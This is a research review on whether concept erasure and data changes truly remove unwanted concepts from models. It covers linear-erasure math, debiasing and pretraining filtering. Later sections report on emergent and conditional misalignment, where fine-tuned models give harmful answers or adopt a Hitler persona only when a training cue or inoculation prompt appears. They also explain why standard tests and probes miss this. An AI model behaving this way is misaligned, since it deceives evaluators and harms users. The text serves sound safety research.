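A two-layer linear network shows how quickly a model can rebuild a concept. Suppose the concept x has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the other input features. The first layer adds u·x to the activation z, so the vector u encodes the concept. The other features also contribute to z, but only the concept's part matters here. A fixed projection P then removes u's original direction, and the output is ŷ = ⟨w, Pz⟩, where w is the second layer's weight vector.

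The concept contributes ⟨Pw, u⟩·x to the output. With the loss ½(ŷ − y)², gradient descent therefore changes u at the rate

du/dt = −E[(ŷ − y)·x] · Pw.

Let β be the concept's coefficient in the best linear prediction of y from all the features. If the model was well trained before the projection, its prediction now lacks the term βx, so ŷ − y equals −βx plus an error unrelated to x. Since x has variance 1, the average E[(ŷ − y)·x] is −β, and

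du/dt = β · Pw.

The new encoding grows in the direction Pw at the rate ‖Pw‖·β. Growth starts immediately because this rate doesn't depend on how much of the encoding already exists. The old encoding doesn't change, because Pw has no component in the removed direction.

For example, let u = (1, 0) and w = (0.8, 0.5), which gives β = ⟨w, u⟩ = 0.8 in a well-trained model. Removing the first coordinate leaves Pw = (0, 0.5). The encoding then grows along the second coordinate at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and after 0.1 units of training time it is (1, 0.04). The concept's coefficient in the output, k = ⟨Pw, u⟩, grows at ‖Pw‖²·β = 0.2. If w stays fixed, this coefficient follows

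dk/dt = ‖Pw‖² · (β − k),

so it rises until it reaches β, and the model then uses the concept as much as it did before the projection.

The bird example doesn't fit this model exactly because species and background always matched. A predictor could put all its weight on either one, so β has no single value. The first equation still holds qualitatively. The network rebuilds its representation of the background to the extent that the background predicts its remaining errors, and the pressure to do so weakens as it learns to recognize the birds.

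The new encoding also overlaps with legitimate features, because the output already depends on them through the direction Pw. Repeated LEACE had a similar effect in the bird images, raising the cosine between the background and bird directions from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50 and from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2. Removing the background direction again would then also remove some of what the classifier needs to recognize birds.

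Stopping training early can preserve part of the benefit if the legitimate features partly predict the concept, because the model then makes up for the loss through them first. Fel and colleagues calculate that when these features explain 90% of the concept's variance, the model uses the concept about 53% as much as before once only 2% of the excess loss remains. If the concept were independent of these features, the model would use it 86% as much as before at the same loss.

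### Removing the concept again and again

A refitted linear probe easily finds the new encoding, so an obvious response is to keep refitting the projection. Fel and colleagues did this with the small network mentioned earlier, which kept using a concept that linear probes could no longer find. The network had one nonlinear block below the projection and one above it. The researchers trained it for 6,000 steps after the first removal and varied how often they refitted the projection. The best possible accuracy on the task was 80.6% with the concept and 65.2% without it.

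| Projection refitted | Variance a linear probe explains | Accuracy just after a fresh removal |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20 steps or slower | 90% to 93% | About 50% |
| Every 10 steps or faster | At most 1.4% | 80% |

With slow refitting, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the concept each time. Removing the new encoding then lowered accuracy to 50%, well below the 65.2% that losing the concept alone could explain, because the removed direction had come to carry legitimate features too.

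With fast refitting, the concept survived in a nonlinear code, and a nonlinear probe explained 99% of its variance. A linear encoding grows quickly, but each refit removes it. The nonlinear code takes longer to develop because it is useless until a later layer can read it. Since the refits don't remove it, it becomes the dominant encoding over thousands of steps.

Fel and colleagues removed the block above the projection and confirmed that using the code requires nonlinear computation. With refits every 10 steps, a nonlinear probe still explained 93% of the concept's variance, but accuracy fell to 50%, because the linear output layer couldn't use the code.

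These results come from a toy network and a single random seed, and the boundary between 10 and 20 steps is not a general rule. With refitting every 20 steps, a similar network first rebuilt the concept linearly, but within 600 to 800 steps all five runs, each with a different seed, had switched to relying on the nonlinear code. A developer who stopped after a few hundred steps would have reached the opposite conclusion about this refitting schedule.

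The evidence from language models is more reassuring so far. In the harmfulness experiment, one method refitted its probe after every update. If the toy result carries over, this should favour a nonlinear encoding. But a nonlinear probe beat a refitted linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC, about the same margin as in a model trained without the penalty.

### What this implies for training data

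The projection changes P but not β, because β depends only on the training data. This equation suggests a conclusion about data that Fel and colleagues don't draw. If a developer balances the data so that the concept no longer helps to predict the label, β is zero and training doesn't push the model to rebuild the encoding. If the developer only hides the direction, training still pushes the model to rebuild it.

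Suppose the label and the background are each +1 or −1 and the other features are independent of the background, as in the derivation. If 90 of 100 images have backgrounds that match the label and 10 don't, β is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. With 50 of each, β is zero. The table uses ‖Pw‖ = 0.5 again and keeps w fixed.

| Matching backgrounds | β | Initial growth of the hidden encoding | Coefficient the model eventually reaches |
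|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who balances the data doesn't need the projection. Without it, and with β = 0, the encoding changes at the rate −k·w, where k is now ⟨w, u⟩. Starting from u = (1, 0) and w = (0.8, 0.5), u moves until it is perpendicular to w, at about (0.28, −0.45). The concept's coefficient in the output falls from 0.8 to zero. But u still has a length of 0.53, so in this model a probe could still read the concept from the activations after balanced data have stopped the output from depending on it.

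Experiments on real classifiers partly support this. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) shows that when labels correlate strongly with an unwanted attribute, ordinary training makes a network's internal representations depend heavily on that attribute. In *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024), balancing an image dataset greatly reduced the information about the label that was found only in the background, and worst-group accuracy rose. Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a frozen network's activations to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. When every training patient with the condition also had a chest drain, worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when the training data was balanced. Because the network was frozen, balancing can only have changed how the classifier used the activations.

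Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, measured how the encoding changes. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, after adding "!!" to a quarter of the examples, 90% of which had the label "neutral". Then they removed examples until the punctuation no longer predicted the label. A score for how easily a probe can extract the punctuation fell from 47.6 to 10.2, but the probe's accuracy fell only from 100% to 97.7%. The punctuation was less prominent but still readable, as the linear model would predict. Two other methods, which changed the training objective instead of removing examples, left the score at 42.9 and 48.5.

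A concept can fade further when the model has more features to encode than dimensions to hold them. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained 30 small networks to compress 16 independent features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They suppressed the output for one feature, then trained only the other 15 outputs, for which that feature was useless. The length of the feature's encoding fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, and a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.51. When they set the feature to zero in the training inputs, its encoding didn't shrink at all. The feature had faded because its activity disturbed the other outputs, so shrinking its encoding reduced the training loss.

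Even then, a probe built from decision trees had an AUROC of 0.72, down from 0.93, though adding a little noise to the activations reduced the AUROC to chance.

### When balancing is not enough

β measures only what a concept contributes by itself in a linear prediction, and a concept can also matter in combination with others. Joshi and colleagues tested this with a task in which the label is 1 if exactly one of two things is true: the first two symbols of a sequence are identical, or the symbol 2 appears in it. In balanced data, the presence of a 2 says nothing about the label by itself, but the model can't solve the task without it. It stayed easy to read however weakly it correlated with the label. The same happened in the sentence task with word overlap, the share of the second sentence's words that also appear in the first. Balancing left its extraction score at 3.6, compared with 3.5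 before. Word overlap helps to determine the answer once the model takes the rest of the sentences into account, so this is the right outcome.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose waterbirds and water scenes both tend to be bright, so that an image's brightness is the sum of a contribution from the species and one from the background. Even if species and background are perfectly balanced against each other, the best way to infer the species from brightness is to subtract the background's contribution. The background's β is then −1, and a model would rebuild the background if a developer hid it. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, conclude that balancing often fails to remove just the unwanted dependence and can interfere with other remedies, such as regularization. They advise developers to work out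 which variables cause which before balancing.

Proxies for the concept can also stay unbalanced. *CLIP the Bias* (2024), a study of models trained on images and captions, describes cases where balancing the labels against a sensitive attribute isn't enough because other features still link the two. Also balancing those features can break the link, but balancing only some of them can strengthen it.

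Incomplete balancing reduces the original problem but doesn't eliminate it. With 55 matching backgrounds in 100, β is 0.1 and the encoding in the example grows at 0.05 instead of 0.4. But the coefficient still approaches β, and in this model the time it takes to get halfway there doesn't depend on β. More training therefore won't remove the remaining dependence, which will be an eighth of what it was with 90 matches.

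The largest uncertainty is whether any of this carries over to large language models, since none of these experiments balanced a concept in a large language model's training data and then tracked how the model encoded it. A classifier has one label to balance against, but a language model predicts every token, and a concept that is useless for one prediction may be essential for another. A developer could balance a set of hiring decisions so that gender doesn't predict them, but the model would still need gender to choose the right pronouns. Blank and colleagues' advice to take chosen and rejected answers from equally sycophantic models is perhaps the nearest equivalent to setting β to zero. It removes the reward for sycophancy from one stage of training but doesn't remove what the model learned about sycophancy earlier.

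## Does a change of data reach the computation?

When the data is balanced (β is zero), training no longer pushes the model to rebuild a hidden encoding. This suggests that changing the data affects the model's computation more deeply than editing its representations does. Experiments on gender bias, dangerous knowledge, false beliefs and misbehaviour only partly support this idea.

A change of data can remove an unwanted behaviour, weaken it, or confine it to a context, so that it disappears from ordinary conversations but returns when a prompt resembles the training data. A standard test uses only ordinary prompts, so a confined behaviour can appear to have been removed. Two further tests help distinguish these outcomes. One adds cues from the training data to the prompts. The other, *relearning*, trains the model again on the unwanted material and measures how fast the behaviour comes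 back. The table gives the expected results.

| What happened to the behaviour | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a training cue | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Absent | Absent | As slow as in a model that never had it |
| Weakened | Rarer | Also rarer | Faster |
| Confined to a context | Absent or rare | Still common | Faster |

### Removing gender from word vectors

Researchers first compared the two kinds of change on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it. One widely used set, trained on news articles, completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". To correct this, Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction in 2016 from pairs such as "he" and "she", then set the component along it to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother".

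Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remained after the removal. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before the removal and grouped their vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leaning for 92.5% of the words, down from 99.9% before the removal. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 gender-leaning words predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

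Removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" no longer lies closer to "she" than to "he", but it still lies near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which carry the same stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg also tested embeddings trained with an altered loss that pushed gender into a single coordinate, which users could then drop. Intervening during training was not enough by itself, since the clusters still matched gender for 85.6% of words and the classifier reached 96.5% accuracy.

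### Rewriting the text

In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) changed the text that the embeddings learn from. They built on an earlier method that adds a second copy of the text with the gendered words swapped, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also appears as "the man cleaned the kitchen". A refined version of that method left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person, so that Elizabeth would not become "he". But a passage about Tom, a successful executive, then has "he" in both copies, which strengthens the association the method is meant to weaken.

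Their solution was to swap the names too. They paired 2,500 male first names with 2,500 female ones that were about equally common and equally specific to one gender. In one version, they swapped the words in a random half of the documents instead of adding swapped copies. They then trained new embeddings, repeated the clustering test, and scored how closely the clusters matched gender.

| Method | Fall in score, news text | Fall in score, Wikipedia |
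|---|---|---|
| Swapping gendered words and names in the text | 58% | 39% |
| Removing gender directions, using the same names | 11% | 1% |

The second row shows that the longer word list doesn't explain why swapping worked. Swapping also preserved legitimate knowledge about gender. On analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", embeddings trained on swapped text made fewer errors than untreated ones. On the news embeddings, the best version of direction removal raised the error rate from 9.3% to 27.1%.

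Changing the text did not remove all of the gender structure. After names were swapped in Wikipedia text, a nonlinear classifier could still recover words' original gender leaning with 88.9% accuracy. On tests of direct associations, such as between male words and mathematics, removing directions worked slightly better than swapping. Some of the remaining structure may be harmless. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that "engineer" and "car" probably belong together for reasons largely unrelated to gender.

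### Which layer changed?

Word embeddings make no decisions, so these studies could test only whether gender was readable. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) instead fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to predict people's occupations from short biographies. A single linear layer on top of RoBERTa turned its final activation into a prediction.

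After training RoBERTa on edited data, the researchers tested whether the change went deeper than the top layer. They froze RoBERTa and retrained only the top layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. If the bias returned, the activations must have kept the information that the bias depends on.

They measured readability by *compression*, the number of bits needed to transmit the gender labels without a probe's predictions divided by the number needed with them. If 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits without the probe and 250 with it, the compression is 4. For bias, they calculated how much more often the model recognized women than men in each occupation, then correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. A correlation of zero would mean that the model's errors don't follow the stereotype.

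| Change to the biographies | Compression of gender | Bias | Bias after retraining the top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Dropping examples until each occupation has equal numbers of men and women | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Repeating examples to the same end | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Deleting first names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples worked best on the standard test, but most of the benefit was in the top layer. The improvement over the untreated model fell from 0.44 before retraining to 0.08 after it. The researchers also trained a top layer on the balanced data with RoBERTa frozen throughout, so the activations couldn't change, yet bias still fell to 0.15. This fits the two-layer model in the previous section, where balanced data stopped the output from depending on a concept without erasing its encoding.

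Deleting names and gendered words, by contrast, made gender much harder to read. Little bias returned with retraining, but by this measure the deletion had reduced bias only slightly, so there was little to return. It did better on some of the other measures.

Swapping gender in the training text changed both behaviour and activations in a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. The untreated model scored 6.6 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training text cut the gap to 2.3 points. After retraining on the original data, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the untreated model, so more than half of the improvement remained.

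### Making a shortcut count for less

Training can even make a concept easier to read from a model's internals while making the model rely on it less. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often learn the shortcut of assuming that the second sentence follows if it repeats part of the first verbatim.

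The debiasing methods in their study change the loss, not the text. In one of them, a weaker model learns the shortcut, and the main model's loss on each example is multiplied by

(1 − p_b)^γ,

where p_b is the probability that the weaker model gives to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 2, an example that the shortcut gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01. An example to which it gives only a 10% chance of the right label has a weight of 0.9² = 0.81. If the weaker model is fixed, this has the same effect on average as keeping one in 100 examples of the first kind and 81 in 100 of the second. The method therefore resembles dropping examples, although it leaves the dataset alone.

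In the most successful version, accuracy on sentences designed to defeat the shortcut rose from 6.5% to 57.6%. But the compression of the shortcut also rose, from 3.2 to 4.7, and a larger γ raised it further. In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the models that resisted a shortcut better also tended to make it easier to read, though each correlation comes from only six to eight models. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found a similar rise for most debiasing methods, but its own method, DCT, lowered the readability of several shortcuts.

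A model may need to detect shared words to do the task, as in Joshi and colleagues' experiment with balanced data, so higher readability does not necessarily mean that debiasing failed.

These studies suggest that the kind of data change matters. Dropping, repeating or reweighting examples changes how useful a concept is but leaves it in the text for the model to encode. Deleting or swapping words changes what the model can associate with the concept. The pronoun task is an exception, since removing names and other named entities made gender slightly easier to read and didn't reduce the bias. Orgad and colleagues also note that social biases may respond differently from shortcuts like word overlap, but they leave the reason as an open question.

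Edits to representations can also change a model's behaviour. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model, that stored gender in a small part of its input embeddings. Changing the bias in those embeddings also changed the bias in the model's downstream behaviour. An edit at the input may work better because every later layer computes from it.

### Knowledge that a model never acquired

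Relearning gives much clearer evidence that a data change can go deeper. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared filtering pretraining data with editing a finished model's activations. Both methods were meant to produce models that lacked certain biological knowledge, a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged documents that might cover the unwanted topics. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. The weaker filter differed only in the final stage of pretraining, where a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and put some back.

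For comparison, they applied *circuit breaking* to a model trained on unfiltered data. This method aims to scramble whatever the model computes about the harmful topic. It trains a small set of additional weights so that the model's activations on harmful text end up at right angles to their original values, while its activations on harmless text stay the same.

On ordinary tests, the two approaches were about equally good at suppressing the knowledge, and neither did much damage to other abilities. When the researchers trained the models further on general text from Wikipedia, the knowledge quickly returned in the circuit-broken models but not in the filtered ones. That text could not plausibly have taught the specialized facts, so the circuit-broken models must have kept most of them.

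The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted topics, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. This is close to the case in the first row of the table above, because the model never had the knowledge and has to learn it from the beginning.

Filtering removed the facts, but the filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit-broken models mostly did not, so combining filtering with circuit-breaking protected better than either method alone. No combination withstood further training followed by a prompt with the relevant passage.

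Filtering also seems to work less well for tendencies than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to retrain towards harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones, and examples in the prompt could still elicit it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise fact comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text. If so, we can infer little about filtering for deception or sycophancy from the success of filtering for biology. The failed attempts to filter sycophancy out of Dolci are consistent with this explanation.

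These experiments measured knowledge mainly with multiple-choice and similar questions, and the models were much weaker than current ones. The researchers did not examine how the absence of the knowledge shows up inside a filtered model, but they have released the models so that others can. A filtered model would be a useful reference for testing any tool said to detect erased knowledge, since it shows what the tool reports when the knowledge was never there.

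### Beliefs that training documents create

Data can also add information to a model, but the model may only repeat it rather than use it in reasoning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts in three ways: with a persuasive prompt, by editing the weights associated with the fact, and by training on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the fact were true. They mixed the documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text so that the model wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

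A fact counted as deeply believed if the model applied it in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it the same way as true statements. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven.

| Method | Uses the fact in related tasks | Keeps to it under challenge | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
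| Prompt | Usually | Often gives it up | Differs from that of true statements |
| Weight editing | Rarely | Rarely | No sign of a coherent belief |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Often resembles that of true statements |

The documents changed the model's behaviour well beyond their subject matter. The model kept to most of the false facts even after being told that its recent training had contained a falsehood, and it often defended them through four rounds of argument with another model. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of the same description, which suggests that variety helped the beliefs spread.

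The result was different for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Probes could also distinguish such beliefs from genuine knowledge. Training had apparently not replaced the correct law, and which law the model used depended on the type of question.

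A developer can create this dependence on context deliberately. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept false facts when a prompt lists them. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those produced by a prompt alone, but the models abandoned them more easily under repeated challenge than beliefs learned through ordinary training on documents.

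Synthetic documents can also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues tried to reinforce their filter by adding documents with incorrect biology, but in many cases this raised the filtered models' scores on tests of the unwanted knowledge. They suspect that the documents taught the models to recognize likely answers to test questions. They also think that rewriting documents one at a time didn't give the models a coherent false account to learn.

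### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

The clearest evidence of confinement comes from work on *emergent misalignment*, in which models trained on insecure code can learn wider misbehaviour, such as giving harmful advice or expressing extreme views. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several changes to the training data that developers might use to prevent or repair this.

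Their standard test used eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another model judged the answers. They then repeated the questions with a cue from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, one cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

| Change to the training data | Model | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
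|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code mixed with 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code mixed with 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
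| Insecure code requested for teaching purposes | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

In GPT-4o, reducing the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% barely changed the rate of misbehaviour with the cue. Adding a little harmless chat was enough to remove the misbehaviour from the standard test, but the cue could still elicit most of it even after a lot was added. On some questions, the rate with the cue was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code. The same general pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, with both insecure code and bad security advice.

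The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary version of "I feel bored", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The trained model did as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness. GPT-4.1 also showed some misalignment without any mention of fish or the sea.

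Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. With the cue, the rate was 0.41%, far below 22.3% but still about ten times the rate without the cue, so the misbehaviour remained partly confined to the cue. By these measures, the later training mainly weakened the misbehaviour. The 0.41% figure is imprecise because it represents about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, in each of three training runs), and the misaligned answers came mostly from two questions.

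These two cases differed in the amount of data as well as the order of training. Later training may also work less well in larger systems. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by Anthropic in which safety training on chats eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Inoculation prompts can become cues

A model trained with an inoculation prompt may learn to misbehave whenever it sees a similar prompt. Tan and colleagues noticed that prompts mentioning insecure code could bring the misbehaviour back, and Dubiński and colleagues later found that harmless prompts could too. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", a prompt describing it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers. The same description did not have this effect on the original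 model or on one trained on secure code.

Even an instruction with the opposite meaning can act as a cue. In one experiment, researchers hid 90 examples with answers that matched Hitler's biography among 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 asked for the same unusual answer format. After training on this data without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked for its name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added.

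Nine of the ten models almost never called themselves Hitler without the inoculation prompt, but with it they did so nearly every time, more often than models trained without inoculation. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates. Results varied widely between training runs, from 0% to 90% for one loosely similar prompt. A second inoculation prompt, worded differently, was much safer because only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

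A wrong instruction may work as a cue because the training data had no examples with similar wording but a different meaning. The models only had to distinguish examples with the prompt from ordinary use without it, and a few shared words are enough for that.

These experiments trained models on text from other sources, while reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. To approximate reinforcement learning, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written under the inoculation prompt. With that prompt present, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Prompts with a related or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. The benefit was absent in Qwen3-32B.

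Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% after training on answers generated without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on answers together with the reasoning that led to them. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from the second dataset and trained on the answers alone, misalignment was 6.3%, so the reasoning text explains only part of the drop. None of these experiments used actual reinforcement learning. Anthropic has reported that inoculation during reinforcement learning reduces emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in tests without the training prompt.

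### When harmless data makes things worse

In the mixing experiments, the bad examples were harmful by themselves, and harmless data limited where the harm appeared. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that some bad examples had little or no effect when a model trained only on them, but produced misbehaviour tied to a cue when mixed with similar harmless examples. This happened with several traits in small language models, and also in a small image classifier.

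Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. Suppose every bad example involves the same task and contains the same cue. The data then can't show whether the unwanted trait goes with the task or with the cue, and a model biased toward small changes will mostly attribute it to the task, the more prominent feature. In ordinary conversation the task is absent, so the trait doesn't appear, even if someone mentions the cue. Adding harmless examples of the same task without the cue rules out the task as the explanation. To fit all the data, the model must then attribute the trait to the cue, which can also occur in ordinary conversation.

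This also limits balancing. Harmless examples can weaken a trait's association with the feature a developer is watching, as intended, but strengthen its association with one that nobody has thought of. β can therefore fall for the first feature and rise for the second.

The regression model is only a simplified hypothesis. It doesn't explain why enough bad examples sometimes have an effect without any harmless data, or why the choice of optimizer matters. The researchers also constructed the data themselves and did not test large models or pretraining. Even so, their result means a developer can't establish that a batch of data is harmless by training on it alone, because its effect may depend on the rest of the mixture.

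### What behaviour leaves open

Even without hidden cues, passing a standard test is weak evidence that misaligned behavior has been removed. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, its true rate on those questions could still be about 0.37%, since a model with that rate would pass about one time in 20. More samples would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't detect misalignment that appears only with a cue the test leaves out. Developers can build cues from their training data if they know which examples were harmful. Otherwise they have to guess, and some of the cues above would have been hard to guess.

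The tests with cues, by Dubiński and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues, measured only behaviour, so they don't show what happened inside the model either. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning causes both a general shift towards misbehaviour and a tendency to misbehave that depends on context, and that the remedies mainly reduce the first. Their results fit this account, but at least two mechanisms could produce them. The model might have kept a general capacity for misbehaviour that only a cue now activates, or lost that capacity and learned a separate response to the cue.

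Activation patching could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could train one copy of a model on insecure code alone and another on the mixture, then find activations in the first copy that make it give misaligned answers to ordinary questions. If inserting those activations into the second copy had the same effect without a coding cue, its later layers could still turn them into misbehaviour, and the mixture would mainly have changed when those activations arise. If inserting them had no effect, the mixture probably changed the later computation too, although the two copies might instead encode the same thing in different directions. Testing a direction fitted on the second copy's own activations, with and without the cue, would help rule out this second explanation.

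Probes, like behavioural tests, need to be run on prompts that contain the cue. If a model represents its misaligned persona only when the cue is present, even an accurate probe will miss it on ordinary prompts. Outside researchers can't probe GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't give them access to the activations. They can probe DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public and whose misaligned behaviour was also confined to prompts with the cue.
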